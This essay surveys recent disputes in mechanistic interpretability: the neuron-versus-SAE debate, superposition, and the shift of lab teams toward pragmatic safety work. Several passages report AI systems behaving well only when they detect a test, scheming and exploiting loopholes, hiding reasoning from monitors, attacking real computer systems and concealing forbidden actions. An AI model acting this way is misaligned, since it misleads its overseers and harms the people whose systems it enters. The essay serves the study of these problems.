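The case for SAEs rested on the belief that neurons are hopeless as units of analysis. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes a consensus that researchers must move beyond them. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire attacked that consensus in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and others misread the evidence that had convinced the field, some of which he had published himself.

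The best-known piece of evidence was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The educational project AISafety.info told beginners that, as far as anyone could tell, no shared feature explained this. Cammarata had seen the images that activate the neuron most strongly hundreds of times. When he spent a few seconds considering what they had in common, he saw that they were all V-shaped. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also fires for foxes and flames with the same outline, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

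He also withdrew the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons would collect it. He now says that nothing in the network collects it. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. He attributes InceptionV1's messy final layer to the network's design. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

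If these claims are right, they remove evidence for superposition but don't show that it never happens. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that earlier tests of the hypothesis used toy models whose features the experimenters had chosen. Polysemantic neurons could also have other causes, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

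The estimates for language models have changed enormously since 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports one new estimate, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic, provides another.

| Estimate | Model | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | One-layer model | A person's rating out of 14 | Median neuron scored 0 |
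| Cammarata's OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Quality of automated explanations | About 1.7% interpretable |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | One main job, often with related offshoots | About 90% of neuron poles |
| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B and others | Adds two unrelated concepts at once | 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

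A neuron may do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so each sign counts as a separate neuron pole.

The two figures for GPT-2 XL are the most revealing because they describe the same network. Its neurons have not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser criterion, or both. Sampling error explains little of the rise, since a random sample of 500 gives an error of only about four percentage points. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

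Cammarata admits that his percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. In one example, a neuron that detected "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He calls this recursive generalization and counts it as one job with offshoots. Nanda told the press that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

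Goodfire's technical paper, published on 10 November, depends less on taste. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) complain that the usual approach has to "transform the model before normal science can begin", and they try to show that this is unnecessary. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small blocks of neurons called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

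Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss starts at 2.0, a rise of 2.9% adds 0.058, which lowers a typical p by only about 6%, since e^−0.058 is about 0.94. But the loss would rise just as much if 99% of tokens were unaffected and p fell by a factor of about 330 on the remaining 1%. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases, and the difference matters to anyone looking for rare, dangerous behaviour.

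Tigges and colleagues also traced what makes each neuron fire and what later parts of the network do with its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the team accepts that some are truly polysemantic. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting it.

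The 95% figure may overstate how well the judge would do in an audit. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for every real case. Simulation is a more demanding test because the description has to replace the neuron inside a working model.

The paper's finding of sparse activity is not evidence against superposition, because features can overlap safely only if few of them are active at once. Its finding that most neurons have one main role does count against superposition, at least as a description of neurons, but doesn't bear on the residual stream. A large model may have over a million neurons, each of which writes its own fixed pattern into the residual stream, a list of a few thousand numbers. No more than a few thousand patterns can be fully separate in a list that long,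 so most of them must overlap even if every neuron has one main role. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that no single tool will prevail and that the residual stream and attention will need their own methods.

Within three weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) published the most detailed challenge to the 92% figure, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had not pruned the one expert that processes every token. If that expert is included, the pruned model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

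inneratom-ai then asked how many neurons 23 open models need if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which supports Goodfire's view that bigger models are sparser. But the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person trying to explain one prediction in full would have twenty times as many neurons to consider. Cammarata would reply that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. That may help somebody who wants to know what one neuron does more than somebody who wants to be sure that nothing has been missed.

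Nanda's deeper objection is that a neuron for pointed objects may look harmless and still, in combination with a neuron for socks, form part of a plan to take over the world. Goodfire's results may also depend on the texts it used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes harder texts, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and text with patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. An explanation that works only on familiar text would fail in the situations where people most want interpretability.

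Support has come from outside Goodfire too. The research organisation Transluce had shown in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. Shone and Dunlap asked what a neuron contributes rather than what makes it fire. Whatever activates a neuron, it adds a·w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is a fixed vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the token "John", for John the Ripper and for Saint John.

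*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also reports that neurons are useful for steering models, about as well as trained methods, and for helping an auditor find hidden behaviour in a modified model. Neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs also did worse than similar classifiers in 2025. Neurons need no training, so the result counts less against them than against SAEs, but being readable has not yet made them the best detectors.

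The dispute is too recent to settle, but if Cammarata is right even about InceptionV1, the history counts against the epistemic explanation. Anyone could have downloaded the network and tested the cat-and-car neuron on V-shaped pictures. For more than six years, apparently nobody did, including the people who had made the neuron famous. The check was easy, but nobody had a reason to do it once papers and tutorials had presented the neuron as a settled example. The institutional explanation better accounts for how an exemplar can mislead a field in this way.

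Better tools are also part of the explanation, since Cammarata relied on AI assistance that did not exist in 2020. Loyalty to a sponsor's method doesn't explain much about who changed sides, since Goodfire had promoted SAEs and Anthropic published its own researchers' case for neurons on its website. But Goodfire gains from a striking new result, which is a reason to wait for outsiders to test the 90% figure, as inneratom-ai has promised to do.

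### How long the errors lasted

The corrections arrived at very different speeds.

| Claim | Time until the main correction | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| The Othello model does not represent the board linearly | 5 months | Epistemic |
| Finding a fact shows where to edit it | 11 months | Epistemic |
| SAE features are the network's own units | About 16 months | Epistemic for the correction, institutional for the scale of the work |
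| The "Mary" circuit keeps 87% of the behaviour | 20 months | Neither clearly; the field lacked a standard |
| Induction heads account for much of learning from prompts | About 3 years | Epistemic, but slow |
| The cat-and-car neuron combines unrelated things | More than 6 years, if the correction stands | Institutional |

Researchers most quickly overturned claims that predicted the result of a particular experiment. For example, if a fact has to be edited where it is stored, edits elsewhere should fail, and that can be tested. The claim about the cat-and-car neuron lasted longest. It was a judgement that cats and cars have nothing in common, which no single experiment could establish. Full access to a network speeds up the correction of experimental predictions much more than the correction of such judgements. The epistemic explanation therefore works best for results about interventions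 and worst for the concepts researchers use to describe them.

Researchers have long mistaken what is readable for what matters. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) reported that DeepMind researchers deleted the most easily interpreted neurons in image networks, such as "cat neurons", and performance hardly changed. They concluded that people should study all the neurons, not just the legible ones. Although the experiment was easy to run and its lesson was clear, five years later researchers were again judging a method largely by how legible its features looked.

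All of these findings are famous, which attracts people who want to test them. An ordinary workshop paper about one behaviour of one model may never be retested, so the cases in the table probably make the field seem more self-correcting than it is. A fairer test would draw 100 interpretability papers at random and repeat their main experiments, including a comparison with a simple baseline and a trial on an untrained network. If 60 of the 100 held up, the true rate would probably lie between about 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to show whether most of the field's findings are reliable. Researchers can download most of the models, so the test would mainly take time.

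## Comparing fields and watching sponsors change direction

Full access to networks helped researchers correct many famous findings, but most of those researchers also benefited from the field's money, tools and training. To separate the effect of access from the effect of this support, we can look for people who had the same access without the same sponsors, and for people who had comparable sponsors but studied a different subject. We can also examine what happens when a sponsor changes direction, as two of the largest have now done.

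### An older field with the same access

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, were looking inside neural networks before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace focused studies of this kind back to 2016. The BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL added a separate interpretability track to its main conference.

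These researchers trained probes, studied what single neurons and attention heads respond to, and altered activations to test their effects. They also corrected one another. In 2018 and 2019, for instance, critics showed that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings, which are untrained lists of numbers, than from trained ones. Others responded by using proper baselines and simpler probes. The older field therefore had shared methods, papers that built on one another and criticisms that changed how people worked, without a frontier laboratory setting its agenda.

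Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he was working on image networks. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from the dominant method in that field, which was to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's decision. Circuits were a new idea in computer vision. But when Olah and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already working on the subject. Many of the people who followed Olah's group came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, and did not know the earlier work. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and the reading lists in popular tutorials started with work from 2021 or 2022.

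As a result, the newcomers rediscovered things. Two groups had applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020, but in his guide to the field, Nanda credited it to the 2022 paper that edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. NLP researchers had been publishing on sparse encodings since 2018. The most damaging case may be the control experiment with untrained networks. Probing researchers knew to worry about random baselines by 2019, but nobody published the result about SAEs and random weights until early 2025. Here the separation between the two sets of institutions slowed the accumulation of knowledge, because many researchers never read about lessons that others had already learned.

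Some of the circuit research was new. Earlier researchers had described attention heads one at a time, whereas the work on induction heads explained how two of them cooperate, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this excited the older community. Circuit researchers overlooked earlier work, but so did others. One complaint in Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper, from the BlackboxNLP founder Yonatan Belinkov, was about research by Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling models through their representations, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend in place of circuits.

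Two communities studied the same networks under different institutions, and both developed shared methods and a literature that built on itself. That supports the epistemic explanation of why interpretability looks cumulative. The evidence on growth points more toward institutions. Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the side of the older community, yet they credit interpretability's popularity to the newer one, citing its energy, its millions in grants from effective altruist charities and, half in jest, its free pizza. Their account deserves some weight because they would presumably have preferred to credit their own colleagues. They also observe that many NLP researchers began calling their work mechanistic to join the conversation. Some of the field's apparent growth is therefore relabelling, and counting papers that use the term would exaggerate that growth.

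Timing confounds the comparison, because the newer community arrived when language models had become much more interesting. At a leading machine-learning conference in 2020, over three times as many papers cited work from the main computer-vision conference as cited work from any ACL conference, so most of the field still saw language as a side topic. If Olah had started by studying language in 2016 with the same backing, he might have attracted little notice.

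### Agent foundations and debate

Agent foundations is the attempt to describe mathematically how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. The best-known organization working on it was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that was well funded by the standards of the time. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and in 2020 it gave $7.7 million over two years. The second grant alone was probably larger than the total Open Philanthropy awarded for interpretability in 2022.

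MIRI's researchers did produce something like an exemplar. In 2016 they described logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities are reasonable in the sense that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits against them while risking only a limited amount. An outside machine-learning expert reviewed the work very favourably, which helped persuade Open Philanthropy to increase its support. But logical induction did not lead to a long series of papers by many groups. Like the early writers on optics, MIRI's researchers went on to introduce new frameworks, each with its own basic definitions, publishing Cartesian frames in 2020 and finite factored sets in 2021. In 2024 MIRI turned to policy and public communication and parted with its agent-foundations team.

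MIRI's research produced interesting results with several million dollars of funding, but it did not look very cumulative. The natural explanation is that the subject offers no quick experiment to choose between two frameworks. However, MIRI also differed from interpretability's sponsors in ways unrelated to the subject. It employed few researchers, had weak ties to universities, and announced in 2018 that it would keep most results from its new research directions private by default. Outsiders cannot build on work they have not seen, so secrecy, rather than the subject, may explain part of why the research did not look more cumulative.

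Scalable oversight is a better comparison, because laboratories and foundations have both supported it and researchers can run experiments without reading a network's internals. Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards supported about as many people in the closely related area of human feedback as in interpretability. Laboratories do not publish what they spend on either area.

The best-known proposal for scalable oversight is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei described in 2018, when all three were at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that, in experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could hide a flaw in an argument so long and complicated that the honest one could not find it. In 2025 Irving and two colleagues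 published a new protocol that avoids this problem under certain assumptions.

Several groups tested debate on the same set of reading-comprehension questions, with a judge who could not see the full text. In 2022 researchers found that a single round of arguments did not help human judges. In 2024 a team led by Akbir Khan had language models debate over several rounds, and human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without debate.

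Debate research looks much more like normal science than agent foundations does. A field evidently does not need readable weights to acquire an exemplar, a shared test and papers that respond to earlier papers. The contrast with MIRI suggests that feasible experiments matter more than money alone. It does not explain why debate has attracted fewer newcomers than circuits and SAEs did. If Nanda is right about safety research in general, debate had worse marketing and fewer tutorials. But it also started late, because models could not argue well enough for such experiments until about 2023.

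### Google DeepMind's reasons

Two companies' changes of strategy allow a different kind of comparison, because the people and the networks stay the same while the people's aims change. On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering in order to work on problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe.

The team's first reason is that there is more to study. Unlike earlier models, current ones sometimes scheme, exploit loopholes or behave better when they notice a test, and researchers can also train such behaviour into a model on purpose. The second is disappointment with ambitious work, the team's own and other people's. Most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools. SAEs leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away. When a researcher removes one part of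 a network, other parts also compensate, so the experiment understates what the missing part did.

A Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 researching SAEs and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with few active features. The numbers improved, but nobody could say what a given amount of error meant for understanding a model. The researchers think they learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could do what they hoped. They learned much more once they tried to use SAEs for something, and those attempts led to the negative results they published. They then cut back on SAEs because the method did not seem useful enough to justify the work the field was putting into it, though they still recommend it for exploration.

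The Google DeepMind team's favourite example of the new approach comes from a competitor, Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in its tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that represented "this is a test" and subtracted it, which raised the rate to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The Google DeepMind team points out that if the direction also contained something to do with misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. They doubt that this happened but think it is important to check.

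Most of these reasons are responses to evidence. The team had published its negative results on SAEs about eight months before it announced the new strategy. The day after the announcement, Nanda also began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with case studies that had influenced him. Another reason is the team's forecast that human-level AI is likely enough within two to five years to favour work that would be useful by then. Someone confident of a longer wait could accept all the same evidence and continue the earlier work.

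The company's needs are harder to see in the announcement. The team denies that it had to prove itself useful to Google and says it has a lot of autonomy. Employees would be unlikely to say anything else. But the denial is plausible, because several researchers outside the large AI companies, including Stephen Casper, had argued for a similar approach earlier. Still, a company needs to check a model before releasing it, and only people inside the company can easily do that. Working at Google may have affected which useful problems the team noticed, even if managers never asked it to change direction.

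### Anthropic's change a year later

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year and two days after Google DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (by June 2028 at the latest). It would also continue basic research on how models think and generalise, but at different levels of abstraction.

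Lindsey begins with changes in the models. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will need monitors that read activations directly. Lindsey is responding to evidence, but it is evidence about models rather than about whether interpretability has succeeded.

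It also suggests that the two pragmatic teams may diverge. Nanda's team advises people to try the simplest method first, and solved its shutdown puzzle by reading what the model had written. Lindsey worries that this will work less and less often. Nanda's team stopped insisting on looking inside the network partly for the sake of near-term usefulness, which Lindsey sees as a reason to look inside.

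Lindsey's other main reason is closer to a company need. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so somebody had to find out why. His team has put a lot of work into these investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. He lists "legible public communication" about the causes as one of the needs. A company whose model has broken into another organisation's systems would have to explain itself to customers and governments even if interpretability were a poor way of finding the answer. But the questions are real, and outsiders also benefit from good answers.

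The whole company was moving in the same direction. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic had just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers and the change in Lindsey's team probably both reflect the same rise in concern about what the models were doing. The transfers cannot have caused the change, which Lindsey dates to the preceding year. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas Lindsey cites incidents as a reason for his team's new priorities.

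Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both stopped giving priority to the complete explanation of a network, but neither has clearly withdrawn its support for interpretability. Google DeepMind's team kept its researchers, and Anthropic seems to want more from interpretability. Google DeepMind's team changed course in the year that the main negative results about SAEs appeared, while Anthropic did not announce its change until the end of 2026. As with Open Philanthropy and Anthropic in early 2025, sponsors who could read the same published evidence made different decisions.

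Work can remain cumulative after such a change. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It uses Jacobians, tables of how strongly a small change in each activation would affect later ones, averaged over many positions. Researchers outside Anthropic improved it in a version called the R-lens. In October, Anthropic described a third version, the J++ lens, from a Fellows project led by Kola Ayonrinde, who also co-wrote the philosophical papers on explanation. It keeps the R-lens improvement and learns to discard groups of activations that add mostly noise. In the project's own tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either of the others, though this does not establish whether it catches dishonest reasoning. Researchers developed the tool through the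 usual chain of small improvements, and it suits the new priorities because it might reveal reasoning that a model does not write down.

### Objections to the pragmatic turn

The most fundamental objection came from a commenter on the Google DeepMind post, who thought that asking how research will pay off steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and a rule that work must pay off within ten years would have served them badly. The commenter also worried that a generation of safety researchers had settled for small reductions in risk and might forget that a fundamental understanding of intelligence was ever a goal, but later explained that this complaint was mainly about other parts of the field. Someone else replied that most progress comes from modest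 steps, and that many people sincerely believe such steps can make AI much safer.

Interpretability's own history gives the objection some support. The "Mary" circuit began as an explanation of one kind of sentence, and another group later used it to help repair a different behaviour. Nanda's team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But the team argues that the field already has too much, because many researchers enjoy it most. Nobody has measured how the field divides its time, and the team admits that it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

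A related worry, sometimes called the pragmatic trap, is that researchers who always use the simplest method that works on present models may never develop the methods they will need when the simple ones fail. The team recommends exploring an idea for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, with at most one extension, and moving on if no test task can show its value. Cammarata spent many months looking at neurons before he concluded that they were easier to understand than he had thought. Under a strict two-week limit, he might have stopped unless he had found an intermediate result to test. But the limit would also have stopped some of the people who spent 2024 improving SAE reconstruction scores.

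The third worry concerns the test tasks. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. The team raises this problem and gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". If nine in ten of the lies in a test set come with an admission, the detector will catch 90% of the lies in the test but none from a model that has learned not to write its plans down. The team recommends that researchers keep attacking their own results and replace a task once it no longer tracks the real goal. This is sensible advice, but it relies on researchers noticing in time that a task has stopped tracking the goal.

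Another commenter saw the test tasks as a sign of maturity. Kuhn wrote that paradigms win acceptance by outperforming their competitors on a few problems that practitioners regard as acute. If researchers agreed, for example, on which hidden goals an auditor should be able to find, they would have the common standard of success that interpretability has lacked. The history of DARPA's contests suggests that such a standard can also narrow a field, which is one more reason to keep changing the tasks.

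### Who continues the ambitious programme

Goodfire, which gets most of its money from venture investors, is now the most visible supporter of the ambitious programme. Lee Sharkey, who proposed parameter decomposition as a way out of the SAE crisis, joined the company in 2025. Cammarata wants to do "rapid normal science on the network itself", which means looking at neurons and circuits, watching data flow through them, and using many AI agents to test explanations. Like Kuhn, he compares the work to jigsaws and crosswords, because each piece that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours can be.

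Cammarata and the pragmatic teams disagree about whether to try to understand a whole network or only parts of it. Cammarata thinks it may be easier to map everything and then look up the parts of interest than to search for a vague concept such as deception among unexplained neurons. What we call deception may consist of many smaller mechanisms that nobody would know to look for. Nanda's team pictures a network as some legible structure that explains the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. If that is right, researchers can learn a lot from the legible part, but mapping the network gets harder as the map nears completion. Researchers could test this by recording how much effort it takes to explain each additional percentage point of a model's behaviour. Cammarata expects the effort to fall as the map fills in, while the pragmatic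 picture implies that it will rise.

Reactions to Cammarata's essay divided partly by employer and profession. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who hoped researchers could now start turning alignment into a "normal science". Another observer saw OpenAI employees outside interpretability greet the essay as a kind of revelation, while interpretability researchers called it "fine". This was one person's impression of social media, but it fits the view that an attractive result can win over sponsors before specialists accept it.

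Goodfire also does near-term work. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI, one of four by outside groups, is mainly about monitoring and debugging training runs. A company that sells monitoring has to be useful soon, so its customers may gradually move it in the same direction as the two laboratory teams. Goodfire's researchers would say that a complete map is the best basis for a monitor, and they may be right, but investors could lose patience before the map is finished.

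Academics and independent researchers can continue without any of these sponsors if they work on models they can download. But they may struggle to show that their results apply to the systems people worry about most. In a reply to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters regretted that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether its techniques apply to commercial models with secret designs, though at least some of the work probably does.

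### What to expect by the end of 2028

Anthropic published its update in December 2026, so its effect on other people's research will not be visible for some time. A project that a student began last summer, before the update, may become a conference paper in 2027, but it would not show how people responded. The two explanations should differ in several of their predictions for the end of 2028.

| What to watch | Epistemic prediction | Institutional prediction |
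|---|---|---|
| Attempts to explain whole networks | People without ties to the two teams continue on open models | Most attempts stop within a year or two, whatever the results |
| Goodfire's claims about neurons | Attention depends on whether other groups can confirm them | Attention depends on Goodfire's funding and customers |
| Newcomers | They go where experiments are informative, including control and debate | They go where the two teams now recruit and publish |
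| Common methods | They survive the change of aim | Each company's researchers increasingly use their own |

The early signs on the last of these are mixed. The J-lens has passed between Anthropic and outsiders. But *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a field that has given up hope of "One True Technique" and has become more intimidating to follow because of its jargon.

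In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe considered what would happen if the alignment community turned away from mechanistic interpretability. They expected that many researchers might leave and some generous funding might disappear, but that others would carry on out of curiosity and a belief that people should understand the tools they use. The older NLP community was doing this work before the money came, which is a reason to think they were right. The field would be smaller than it is today, as one would expect if the subject sustains the research and institutions determine its size.

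A fall in ambitious research would not by itself show that people were following sponsors, because the published evidence that persuaded the two teams could have persuaded other researchers too. Comparing researchers who depend on those teams for tools, mentors or jobs with researchers who do not would help. Suppose that half the papers in both groups now aim at complete explanation, and that by 2028 the share has fallen to 20% among the dependent researchers and 40% among the others. The 10-point fall among the others would roughly measure the effect of the published evidence, and the additional 20-point fall among the dependent researchers would roughly measure the sponsors' influence. This estimate would be wrong if the dependent researchers had also seen better evidence, such as their mentors' unpublished results. It would be too low if the independent researchers were also copying the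 two teams.
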